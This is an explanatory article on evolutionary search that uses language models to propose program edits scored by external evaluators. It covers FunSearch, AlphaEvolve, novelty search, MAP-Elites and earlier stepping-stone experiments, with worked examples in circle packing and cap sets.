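# Evolutionary search with language models for scientific discovery

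## How a language model and an evaluator search together

Evolutionary search with language models is a method for discovering computer programs and the objects that programs can construct. A language model, an AI system that writes text and code, proposes a change to an existing program. A separate piece of software, the evaluator, runs the changed program and scores the result. The model then bases new proposals on programs that scored well, and this cycle repeats hundreds or even millions of times. Researchers have used the method to construct mathematical objects larger than any on record, speed up matrix multiplication and assign jobs to machines in data centres. Some papers call the method program evolution or code evolution.

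The method descends from evolutionary algorithms, which date back to the 1960s and imitate natural selection. These algorithms keep a population of solutions, alter some of them at random, test the altered ones and favour the better ones. Here, a language model makes the alterations instead. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that brought the method to wide notice. FunSearch was aimed at problems that are "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve". A sudoku is one such problem, since anyone can check a completed grid in a minute. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of how experts follow and steer such searches, gives two conditions for using the method. A program must be able to express the solution, and a computer must be able to run that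 program safely and measure the result reliably.

It is clearer that the method works than why. A record-breaking program may depend on a long series of earlier discoveries, each of which made it possible to find the next. Or the model may have produced it simply because it made so many attempts.

### The loop

Liang and colleagues find the same cycle in all existing systems. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, fit it into six lines of code for AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. In words:

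1. The search picks a parent, the program to change, from the archive, which holds earlier programs and their scores.
2. It builds a prompt from the parent's code, a description of the task and often a few other archived programs.
3. The language model answers with an edit, typically the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
4. The search applies the edit and so obtains a new candidate, meaning a program or construction that goes forward for scoring.
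5. The evaluator runs the candidate and returns one or more scores.
6. The search stores the candidate with its scores and goes back to step 1, until the budget runs out or a score reaches the target.

The terms come from biology. A change to one parent is a mutation, a program that combines two or more parents is a crossover, and the score is the candidate's fitness. The older algorithms made mutations at random, but a language model has the parent's code in its prompt, so its edits usually follow a recognisable idea about what the code does.

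Lecture notes from the University of Virginia describe the step that produces a new candidate as Vary(P) = Generate(Sample(P)), where P is the archive. The language model performs only Generate, and Sample is a fixed procedure that people wrote in advance. The rules for choosing parents, filling the prompt and dividing the budget make up the search strategy, which many papers call a harness. A run is one independent execution of the whole search, beginning from its starting program.

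These rules differ from system to system. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for policies that decide which parts of a language model's stored context to delete when memory runs short. It uses OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. Each prompt contains the full parent program and three to five other programs from the archive. The archive uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps only the best program of each kind. A new candidate enters only if it passes the second stage of testing and outscores the archived program of its kind. FunSearch, by contrast, archives every program that finishes within the time and memory limits and produces valid output.

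### Two circles in a square

For example, suppose the task is to place two non-overlapping circles inside a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate is a short program that outputs a centre and a radius for each circle. The evaluator checks that neither circle crosses a side of the square and that the distance between the centres is at least the sum of the radii. It rejects the candidate if either check fails, and otherwise returns the sum of the radii as the score.

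The starting program might place two circles of radius r in opposite corners of a unit square. Their centres, at (r, r) and (1 − r, 1 − r), are √2 × (1 − 2r) apart, and the circles don't overlap as long as this distance is at least 2r.

| Radius | Distance between centres | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.707 | 0.50 | valid, score 0.50 |
| 0.29 | 0.594 | 0.58 | valid, score 0.58 |
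| 0.30 | 0.566 | 0.60 | overlap, rejected |

Suppose the archive holds only the first program. The model proposes a radius of 0.29, the evaluator returns 0.58, and the new program goes into the archive and becomes the next parent. The model then proposes 0.30. The evaluator rejects it, but only that attempt is wasted, because the archive still holds the program that scored 0.58. Further proposals can approach r = 1/(2 + √2), or about 0.2929, where the circles touch and the score is about 0.586. Enlarging one circle and shrinking the other does not help, since the limit for two circles in opposite corners depends only on the sum of their radii. Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, an online table of records, lists the same value, 0.585786, as the best known for two circles.

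Because each candidate is a program, the model can also propose code that solves the equation for the touching point and reaches the limit at once, instead of approaching it in small steps.

### Hill climbing and local optima

The simplest search strategy is hill climbing, which keeps one current solution, repeatedly tries small changes to it, accepts those that raise the score, and stops when no small change helps. The name comes from picturing the possible solutions as a landscape in which height is the score. The search stops at the first summit it reaches, which may be a local optimum, a solution that scores higher than all those one small change away but not all those further away.

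A hill climber that changes one circle at a time can get stuck with as few as four circles. Suppose it reaches a two-by-two grid of circles of radius 0.25, whose radii add up to a score of 1.00. Each circle touches two walls and two neighbours, so no circle can grow or move on its own without an overlap, and shrinking one lowers the score. Packomania lists a better layout, which scores 1.00679. It has two larger circles (radius about 0.2929) in one pair of opposite corners and two smaller ones (about 0.2105) in the other pair. If the larger circles have radius a and the smaller ones radius b, and each larger circle touches both smaller ones, the four radii add up to 1 + (a − b)², which is more than 1 whenever a and b differ.

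A search that changes one circle at a time can get from the grid to the better layout, but the score falls before it rises. Shrinking two opposite circles to 0.21, while keeping them in their corners, lowers the score to 0.96 and then to 0.92. Enlarging the other two to 0.2925 then raises it to 0.9625 and finally to 1.005. The layout that scored 0.92 is a stepping stone, an intermediate candidate that scores badly but makes a later, better one reachable.

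A hill climber discards the shrunken layout, but an archive may keep it. FunSearch's archive would, because the layout is valid. A MAP-Elites archive would keep it only if it counted as a different kind of solution from the grid, or if its cell were still empty. The search must also pick the layout as a parent at some point. Many systems choose parents at random, giving a candidate with score s a probability proportional to exp(s/T). The temperature T sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. With only the grid (1.00) and the shrunken layout (0.92) in the archive and T at 0.05, the search picks the shrunken layout about one time in six. At a much lower temperature, it would almost never pick that layout and would behave like a hill climber.

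Whether the search gets stuck at the grid also depends on the size of its steps. A search that can adjust all four circles together can improve on the grid immediately, since 1 + (a − b)² rises as soon as a and b differ. A language model can rewrite the whole layout in a single edit, so it can propose unequal circles without going through an intermediate layout. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) suggest that local optima may also be less of a problem for this kind of search because many of them are messy objects that no simple program produces, so a search among programs may avoid them. They did not test this idea separately.

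Research systems commonly use the same task with 26 circles. A layout then consists of 78 numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle, and nobody can work out the best arrangement by hand. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists the successive records as 2.634 before language models were used, 2.63586 from AlphaEvolve, and 2.63598 from ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system. Packomania's entry in August 2026 was 2.635983. The total gain is less than 0.1%, and the task serves mainly as a benchmark that takes little computation to check. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reprints ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for the task. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert mathematician, gives 2.635 as the best known result, and includes hints such as trying larger circles at the centre and smaller ones at the edges.

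In circle packing, an evaluator's tolerance for error can add more to the score than a real improvement does. AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows no overlap, ShinkaEvolve's allows errors up to one ten-millionth, and OpenEvolve's allows errors up to one millionth. Under OpenEvolve's rule, the radius of each of the 26 circles can grow by half a millionth, which adds 0.000013 to the sum of the radii. That is more than twice the latest improvement that Packomania records for 26 circles, from 2.635977 to 2.635983. *ThetaEvolve* searches under the loose rule and then shrinks the radii slightly until the layout passes the strict one.

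### Why the evaluator stands outside the model

Language models often write code that looks right but is wrong. The search can still succeed as long as the evaluator can detect improvements, which it does by running the code, without using the model's explanation. If each proposal has a one in a thousand chance of improving on its parent, the probability that 5,000 independent proposals include at least one improvement is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent.

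If the model graded its own proposals, the same gap in knowledge that caused an error could keep the model from noticing it. The error would then spread to later candidates, because the search uses high-scoring programs as parents.

FunSearch relied heavily on this division of labour. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over slower, better ones, and drew on the order of a million samples from it to get their results. One problem they worked on was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest collection of points, with every coordinate equal to 0, 1 or 2, such that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only four of 140 runs reached that size. The other 136 runs don't weaken the result, since anyone can check the 512 points directly.

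An evaluator must reject errors, but to guide the search it must also score near misses above hopeless attempts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues left theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because they saw no clear way to give proofs graded scores, and Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles when the score doesn't rise gradually as candidates improve. The designer of the evaluator can often make the score more gradual. For example, the two-circle evaluator above rejects radii of 0.30 and 0.45 alike. If it instead subtracted a penalty for the amount of overlap, it would rank the first above the second, and the search could then adjust the first until the layout was valid.

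### What a score can establish

How much to trust a result depends on how it was scored. The most reliable method is an exact checker, which tests a mathematical property directly. For example, a cap set has no three points on a line. Any two points determine the third that would complete a line, so a computer can go through all 130,816 pairs in a 512-point set and check that the third point is absent, using whole-number arithmetic with no rounding. Passing this check proves that the set is valid, but not that it is the largest possible.

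Other evaluators measure something in the physical world or in running software. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix multiplication routine used in training Google's Gemini models, and they scored each candidate by its running time on Google's AI chips. Such a measurement is real but covers only the cases tested. The team therefore collected realistic input sizes from the routine's users, gave half of them to the search, and kept the other half to test whether the speed-up carried over to those sizes.

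A synthetic evaluator replaces the real test when that test is too slow, costly or risky to repeat thousands of times. It may be a simulator, a learned predictor or a language model acting as judge. To improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, Novikov and colleagues scored candidates in a simulator based on historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. A high score showed only that a rule did well in the simulator, so they then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. When they deployed it across the company's machines, measurements agreed with the simulation. A language-model judge is a weaker substitute because a model is again grading a model's work, but AlphaEvolve can use one to score qualities, such as simplicity, that are hard to express as a formula. The search may also find an evaluator exploit, a candidate that scores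 highly through a flaw in the evaluator without solving the problem. This can happen with any evaluator, but especially with a synthetic one.

### Model calls and evaluations

Each turn of the loop requires a call to the language model and an evaluation, and the balance between the two affects how the search runs. FunSearch used 15 processes to make its million model calls and 150 to run evaluations on ordinary processors. It needed each evaluation to take at most about 20 minutes. If every evaluation had taken that long, the 150 evaluators would have been busy for three months. AlphaEvolve makes only thousands of calls, to stronger models, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. They still reduce the computing needed by running tests of increasing difficulty, which remove weak candidates before the stages that need the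 most computing.

Calls to the language model can be a small part of the cost. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method 20 dollars per problem, which paid for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve, or roughly three to four cents a round. They estimated that ShinkaEvolve's published 26-circle run cost about 12 dollars for 150 rounds. Cheaper models can reduce the cost further, though not on every problem. On one easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a model whose output cost about 30 times as much. The cheap model beat the best published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions.

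When evaluation takes almost no time, as with packing circles in a square, the model call is the bottleneck, because a conventional program could test an enormous number of layouts in the time one call takes. Georgiev and colleagues work around this by making each candidate a small search program, rather than one that outputs a construction directly. The program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and its score is the score of the best construction it finds. One slow model call can then produce millions of fast trials.

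## Stepping stones in evolutionary search before language models, 2003 to 2021

Researchers in evolutionary computation studied stepping stones for years before anyone used language models in evolutionary search. Their systems changed programs and networks at random, so a single edit could rarely skip several intermediate steps. This makes the effect of keeping intermediate solutions easier to see in their experiments than in later ones.

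### How long a search has to wait

Suppose a better candidate needs three changes, and each change turns up once in 100 tries. If all three must appear in the same try, the chance per try is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, and the search needs 1,000,000 tries on average. If the search keeps each success and builds on it, it needs about 100 tries for each change, or about 300 altogether.

The gap widens as more changes are needed, which is the basis for the claim that accumulation scales. Getting n changes all at once takes 100ⁿ tries, while accumulating them takes 100 × n. For ten changes, that is 10²⁰ tries compared with 1,000.

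This calculation assumes that the evaluator credits every intermediate and the search keeps it. Suppose instead that the first change earns no credit without the second. A search that keeps only improvements then discards the first change whenever it appears alone, so it must find the first two together. That takes 10,000 tries, and the third change takes another 100, for a total of 10,100. If the evaluator credits only the finished candidate, the search again takes 1,000,000 tries.

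A search that keeps every candidate, credited or not, still needs more than 300 tries, because it must also pick the right candidate as a parent. If only one archived candidate in ten carries the first change, and the search picks parents evenly, the second change takes about 1,000 tries instead of 100. If only one in a hundred carries it, the second change takes about 10,000 tries, and the archive saves almost none. These estimates assume fixed odds and independent tries. No real search meets those assumptions exactly, but experiments show the same pattern.

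### Rewarding simpler functions

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, ran the experiment that most closely matches this calculation. They used populations of 3,600 digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for the energy to run. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself.

A program earned extra energy, and so copied itself faster, if it computed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest function, EQU (for "equals"), compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. A program received no reward for EQU if even one bit was wrong, so it could get there only by way of the simpler functions. Those multiplied its energy supply by between 2 and 16, while EQU multiplied it by 32.

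EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded, even though the EQU-only populations tested more programs on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). The team also ran ten populations in each of 36 environments where one or two of the simpler functions earned no reward. Of these 360 populations, 124 (34 percent) evolved EQU, compared with 46 percent under the full set of rewards. EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments.

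So the populations needed credit for some simpler functions, but no particular one was essential. The programs that gave rise to EQU could already compute between four and eight of the simpler functions, and each simpler function was missing from at least one of these programs. The calculation above has only one path to the goal, but when there are many paths, a search can miss some of the stepping stones and still reach it.

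Because the software records every ancestor, Lenski and colleagues could also examine harmful mutations. In one population they traced in detail, EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step from the ancestor. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half, and only two individuals ever carried that mutation. When the researchers reversed it in the first program to compute EQU, the program could no longer do so.

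They repeated the check in all 23 successful populations. In five, the step immediately before EQU was harmful, and in three of those, EQU depended on it. A hill climber would have discarded those three programs. They survived here because each new program overwrote a randomly chosen neighbour or its own parent, so a weak program could last long enough to reproduce. The check covered only one step in each line of descent, so more than three populations may have needed a harmful step.

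Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by studying a function that could be built from simpler, useful ones. They answer that evolutionary theory requires this. That seems right for biology, but the complaint matters more when designing a search, because someone had to know in advance which simpler functions were worth rewarding.

### Deceptive objectives and novelty search

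When nobody knows which intermediates matter, designers usually score candidates by how close they come to the goal. Such an objective is deceptive if following it leads the search into a dead end. A common illustration is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around a person's fingers when they pull. To get free, they must first push their fingers together, which lowers a score based on how far apart the fingers are. The four circles in a square pose the same difficulty because the score must fall to 0.92 before it can pass 1.00.

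Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed leaving the goal out of the score altogether. Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The fullest account is by Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*. They define the novelty of a candidate x as its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

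ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k candidates whose behaviour is most like that of x, drawn from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. The designer decides what counts as behaviour and how to measure distance.

In the main experiment, a neural network steers a simulated robot through a maze, and the robot's behaviour is defined as the point where it stops. The distance between two behaviours is the squared distance between the two stopping points. With k set to 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7, while one whose nearest neighbours stopped 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 121.7. As more robots stop in the same area, the score for stopping there falls, so the search favours robots that stop elsewhere.

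Lehman and Stanley compared this with a fitness score that rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, and with random selection. All three used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal. In the hard maze, the robot had to travel through areas with much lower fitness to reach the goal.

| Maze | Novelty search | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
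|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, while rewarding closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than selecting at random. NEAT already protects unusual networks from competition, so a lack of diversity doesn't explain this.

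Novelty search still got some help from its designers, who knew that the robot's stopping point mattered and used it to describe behaviour. When they described behaviour only by the distance to the goal, two robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A coarse description worked better if it still distinguished distant places. When they divided the maze into a four-by-four grid, the search still succeeded, but it took about three times as many evaluations.

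Novelty search also worked on a harder task, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its best walkers covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres when the search rewarded distance travelled. The best single walker covered 13.7 metres, against 6.8. Lehman and Stanley point out that novelty search doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one, and suggest handing its best results to an ordinary optimiser. A task like packing 26 circles, where records differ in the sixth decimal place, consists mostly of such refinement.

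### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, used people instead of an evaluator. Visitors saw a screen of images, chose the ones they liked and received mutated versions of them. They could publish the result, and anyone else could branch from it by continuing to evolve it as a new line. The site kept every published image.

By August 2010, Picbreeder held more than 7,500 images, 88.1 percent of which were branched from another image (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). A user typically stopped after 10 to 20 generations, and few would have had the patience to continue alone for the roughly 151 generations behind the average published image, counting those of its ancestors.

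Top-rated images on the site had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, against 0.09 for images in general, so a high rating helped identify stepping stones. But most top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated, and the site would have lost those parents if it had kept only top-rated images.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then tried to evolve six Picbreeder images again on purpose. They used the site's algorithm and image format but replaced the users with a score for similarity to the chosen image. Each run could last up to 30,000 generations.

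| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Picbreeder's users found the Skull in 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 images. Every run that aimed for the Skull failed, though each could generate 4.5 million images. The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which score low on resemblance to a skull. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of similarity would hinder the search further, because it would penalise those ancestors more heavily.

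The same score worked well when the target was close. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave the search the right network structure for the simplest image, so it had to find only five connection weights. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations.

The comparison with Picbreeder has a weakness, however. Nobody on the site set out to make that skull, and Woolley and Stanley picked it as a target only after it had turned out well. It took 74 generations in one lucky lineage among thousands, which doesn't show that a search without a target would reach a skull quickly. People who came to the site wanting a particular kind of image usually failed too. Woolley and Stanley accept that the algorithm might never produce the Skull again, but argue that a search should be judged by whether it keeps producing interesting things. That standard is reasonable for a picture website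 but less useful to a mathematician who wants a larger cap set.

### The argument of "Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned"

The wider argument began in 2007, when Stanley was playing with Picbreeder and a picture of an alien turned into a race car, according to a profile published by SPE, an engineers' society. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extend the lesson from pictures to science, technology and careers. FoAM's reading notes, also titled *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, reproduce much of their reasoning.

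Stanley and Lehman treat every achievement as a search through the space of possible things. They agree that it makes sense to aim at modest objectives, which lie one stepping stone away from what already exists. Ambitious objectives lie many stepping stones away, and the stepping stones seldom resemble the objective. The first computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes were not trying to build computers. Microwave ovens came out of radar equipment, after Percy Spencer noticed in 1946 that it had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Similarly, one ancestor of humans was a flatworm with a symmetrical body.

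If discovery usually works this way, measuring progress by resemblance to a distant goal will mislead the search. Stanley and Lehman conclude that the best way to make great discoveries is to stop aiming at any particular one and instead collect whatever is new and interesting, since each find may lead to others. The academic version of the argument, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), presents the hypothesis that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves".

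The premise about stepping stones is more convincing than the conclusion. The Wright brothers did not invent the engine, but they put one on a glider because they wanted to fly. Examples like this support keeping a wide range of earlier inventions available, but they don't show that the person who takes the last step should have no goal. The examples are also all successes, with no count of the undirected work that led nowhere.

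The argument is also somewhat circular. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve it in a reasonable time. Ambitious problems are deceptive almost automatically under that definition, which leaves open how often the score fails to track progress toward a solution in a given field. Among the digital organisms, for example, 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU did so without depending on a harmful mutation in the step just before. Fixed rewards led to EQU in about half of all the populations, as long as they covered the simpler functions.

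### When most novelty is worthless

A more practical objection is that novelty search will fail in large spaces, where there are endless ways to be new and nearly all of them are useless. The maze without its outer walls tests this directly. A robot that leaves the maze can reach a new stopping point just by heading in a slightly different direction, which teaches it nothing about corridors. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs with the outer walls, but in only 5 of 100 without them. Search guided by the fitness score succeeded in 2 of 100 runs without the walls, which is not significantly different, so the result doesn't show that pursuing the objective works better.

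The size of the space is only part of the explanation. In another test, Lehman and Stanley kept the outer walls and described each robot's behaviour by 200 points along its route instead of one. Each description then had 400 numbers, and the space of possible behaviours was enormous, yet novelty search solved the hard maze with no significant loss of performance. They attribute this to NEAT trying small networks first, since erratic routes generally require large ones. The important factor seems to be how easily a candidate can be new without being useful.

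In their book, Stanley and Lehman answer the objection by saying that the world has its own constraints. A behaviour that exploits how the world works opens up more possibilities than one that doesn't, so a search for novelty gathers information about the world. This fits the walled maze and the walking robot, where physics rules out most trivial novelty, but not the open maze. Lehman and Stanley themselves name pattern classification as another task without such natural limits. Computer programs look closer to the open maze, because a program can be new each time just by printing a different arbitrary number.

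In the waiting-time calculation, novelty that is easy to produce fills the archive with candidates that lead to nothing useful, and the search uses most of its tries on them. Lehman and Stanley suggest a minimal criterion, a basic requirement that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts. On Picbreeder, people filtered candidates by taste, a job that some later systems give to a language model.

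### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites takes a middle course. It keeps different kinds of candidates, as novelty search does, but within each kind it keeps only the best. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out the algorithm:

1. The user chooses a performance score and a few features that describe candidates, such as a robot's height and weight. The user divides each feature into intervals, which together form a grid of cells.
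2. The algorithm generates a first batch of random candidates, measures their scores and features, and places each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, the one with the highest score stays.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate there, sometimes mixing in parts of another.
4. It measures the new candidate's score and features to find the cell where it belongs.
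5. If that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate, the new one takes the place. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
6. It returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The four-circle example shows how much the search depends on the choice of features. If the only feature is the number of circles with a radius below 0.22, the two-by-two grid, which scores 1.00, goes into the cell for zero small circles. Shrinking one circle to 0.21 gives a layout that scores 0.96 and enters the empty cell for one small circle. Shrinking the opposite circle gives the layout that scores 0.92, which enters the cell for two. Enlarging the other two circles then replaces that layout with ones that score 0.9625 and finally 1.005, which is higher than the grid's score.

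Now suppose the feature is the number of circles that touch a side of the square. All these layouts have four such circles, so they compete for a single cell, and the algorithm discards the 0.96 layout at once. MAP-Elites then behaves like a hill climber. The user needs to choose features that place stepping stones in different cells from better-scoring candidates, but doesn't need to know the stepping stones in advance.

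Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that take eight pixels as input and decide whether a pattern is present on both the left and the right. The features were connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, random sampling or a version of novelty search with local competition. It also found better networks overall than the conventional algorithm, which optimized only for performance. Mouret and Clune call these data preliminary.

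Mouret and Clune also found that most of the best networks had parents in nearby cells, but the four complete lineages they traced passed through many distant parts of the grid. A network in one cell had often descended from networks that performed well in other cells. They cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches that each targeted one cell. This experiment tests the value of stepping stones more directly than the lineages do, because it compares searches for the same goals with and without access to one another's intermediates.

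All this takes many evaluations. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) tried to reduce the number. They started from the idea that the best candidates in different cells probably have much in common, even when they behave very differently, and so occupy only a small part of the search space. Purely random changes don't use this similarity.

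## Language models as the source of variation, 2022 to 2023

Random mutation suits neural networks better than programs. A small change to a connection weight usually changes the network's output only slightly, but a small change to code, such as swapping one variable for another, often breaks the program or makes it do something unrelated. Genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves programs, never fully solved this problem. Researchers eased it by choosing, for each new task, a small set of functions and variables that mutations could use. This took expertise and limited the programs the search could find.

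In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) used a language model to generate mutations. The team, most of them at OpenAI, included Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who had developed novelty search.

### A model trained on programmers' edits

When programmers save a change on a site such as GitHub, they record a diff, which lists the lines removed and added, and a short commit message describing the change. A diff model learns from these records to predict the diff from the original file and the message. Lehman and colleagues used one with 300 million parameters, which was small even then. To mutate a program, their search gave the model the code and one of three messages. The message mentioned a change to the main function 40 percent of the time, and otherwise mentioned changed parameters or a small change.

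They compared these edits with random ones on a repair task. The program had to add four bits and return the remainder after division by two. The researchers introduced up to five bugs: four wrong variable names, and a division by three instead of two. A mutation succeeded only if it fixed every bug in one step. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 trials. The diff model could fix all five, and its success rate dropped only with the fifth bug, which was a different kind of mistake from the rest.

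The waiting-time calculation explains the difference. If a random mutation has a 1 in 20 chance of fixing any given bug, its chance of fixing five at once is 1 in 3.2 million. A model trained on programmers' corrections tends to fix all the wrong names together, so extra bugs of that kind barely reduce its chance of success. A search that uses such a model may therefore need fewer intermediate solutions.

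The task was easy for a language model, though. A comment in the code stated what the function should compute, information that random mutation couldn't use, and the correct version is textbook code. The test shows that the model could make several linked changes at once, but not that it could improve on what programmers had already written.

### Walking robots from a single program

The main experiment took place in Sodarace, a simulated world of two-dimensional robots made of point masses and springs. Each candidate was a Python program that produced a list of masses and springs, and the evaluator measured how far the robot travelled over flat ground in a fixed time. MAP-Elites kept the best robot in each of the 1,728 cells of a 12 × 12 × 12 grid of height, width and mass. The model's training data contained no programs of this kind. Early tests showed that its edits worked better when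 the robot-building commands looked like ordinary Python, so the researchers wrote them that way.

Every run began from one of four hand-written programs, each of which produced a robot that moved poorly. There were three runs for each program and 1,024,000 evaluations per run. Most runs filled nearly the whole grid. Those that began from a single square were slower, because a heavy robot needed many joined squares. The search reached the cells for heavy robots only after finding a program with a suitable loop or repeated calls to the square-drawing function, which took a long time in some runs.

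Lehman and colleagues also used the search to improve the diff model, training it further on the edits that had been accepted into the grid. With the retrained model, the search filled more cells with better robots, and a larger share of the edits produced code that ran. Earlier discoveries therefore changed the model that proposed new edits as well as the stock of parents. Preliminary tests of further rounds showed diminishing returns.

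The nine runs that the team kept for the next stage supplied about 280,000 working programs. Language models trained on these programs could design new robots of similar quality and variety. In the last stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward, to train a model to design a different robot for each of several terrains. Training was unstable and sometimes failed. When it worked, the robots usually did at least as well as the best of 1,024 samples from the earlier stages.

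One of the four starting programs led to high scores from the evaluator, but many of its descendants moved chaotically, in ways that seemed to depend on the ground being flat. The team left the runs that began with it out of the training data. The results also depended partly on luck. A wheel evolved in a preliminary run and later did very well on bumpy ground, but no wheel appeared in the final runs.

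Lehman and colleagues compared language-model edits with random mutation only on small repair tasks, so the Sodarace runs don't show how much of their success came from the language model and how much from MAP-Elites.

*Language Model Crossover* (2023) showed that an ordinary code model could generate new variations without being specially trained to write diffs. The prompt lists several existing programs, and the model writes the next one. In Sodarace, about 30 percent of the programs from a six-billion-parameter model produced valid robots, and more examples in the prompt generally helped. FunSearch builds its prompts in much the same way.

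### Cap sets and the function that ranks points

FunSearch, published in December 2023, applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. The best known is the cap set problem, in which a collection of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 must contain no line. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different.

In two dimensions there are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set of the maximum size, four. Any fifth point would complete a line. For example, (2,2) lines up with (0,0) and (1,1), because both coordinates run through 0, 1 and 2. The card game Set, which Scientific American used to introduce FunSearch's result, is the four-dimensional case. Each card has four features with three possible values each, and players look for lines. The largest collection of cards without a line has 20 of the 81.

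Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, far too many for a computer to try every collection. FunSearch therefore used a skeleton, a fixed program in which the language model could rewrite only one function. That function, named "priority", gives each point a number. The rest of the program repeatedly adds the highest-numbered point that doesn't complete a line, until no more points fit.

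The search began with a function that gives every point the same priority. The skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, so it picks exactly the points with no coordinate equal to 2, which gives 8 points in three dimensions and 256 in eight. A better function can be very short. In three dimensions, one such function gives a point (x, y, z) priority 1 if z equals the remainder when x² + y² is divided by 3, and priority 0 otherwise. The skeleton then collects nine points, which is the maximum.

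The skeleton also makes the code much less fragile. Any priority function that runs and returns numbers produces a valid cap set, because the fixed part of the program skips every point that would complete a line. A poor edit usually just yields a smaller set, which the evaluator can still score usefully.

### Prompts, sampling and islands

FunSearch keeps its archive in ten separate populations, or islands, and each new candidate joins the island its parents came from. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the cycle as follows:

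1. The search picks an island at random.
2. It groups the island's programs by their scores on the test inputs and chooses groups with a probability that rises with the score.
3. It draws one program from each chosen group, favouring shorter programs, until it has two.
4. It places the two functions in the prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, and adds an empty function labelled version 2.
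5. The language model completes version 2. It does this four times for each prompt.
6. The evaluators run the results, and the valid ones go back to the same island.

The versions are ordered as if somebody had been improving the file, so the model is likely to continue the improvement. Two functions worked better than one, and a third added little.

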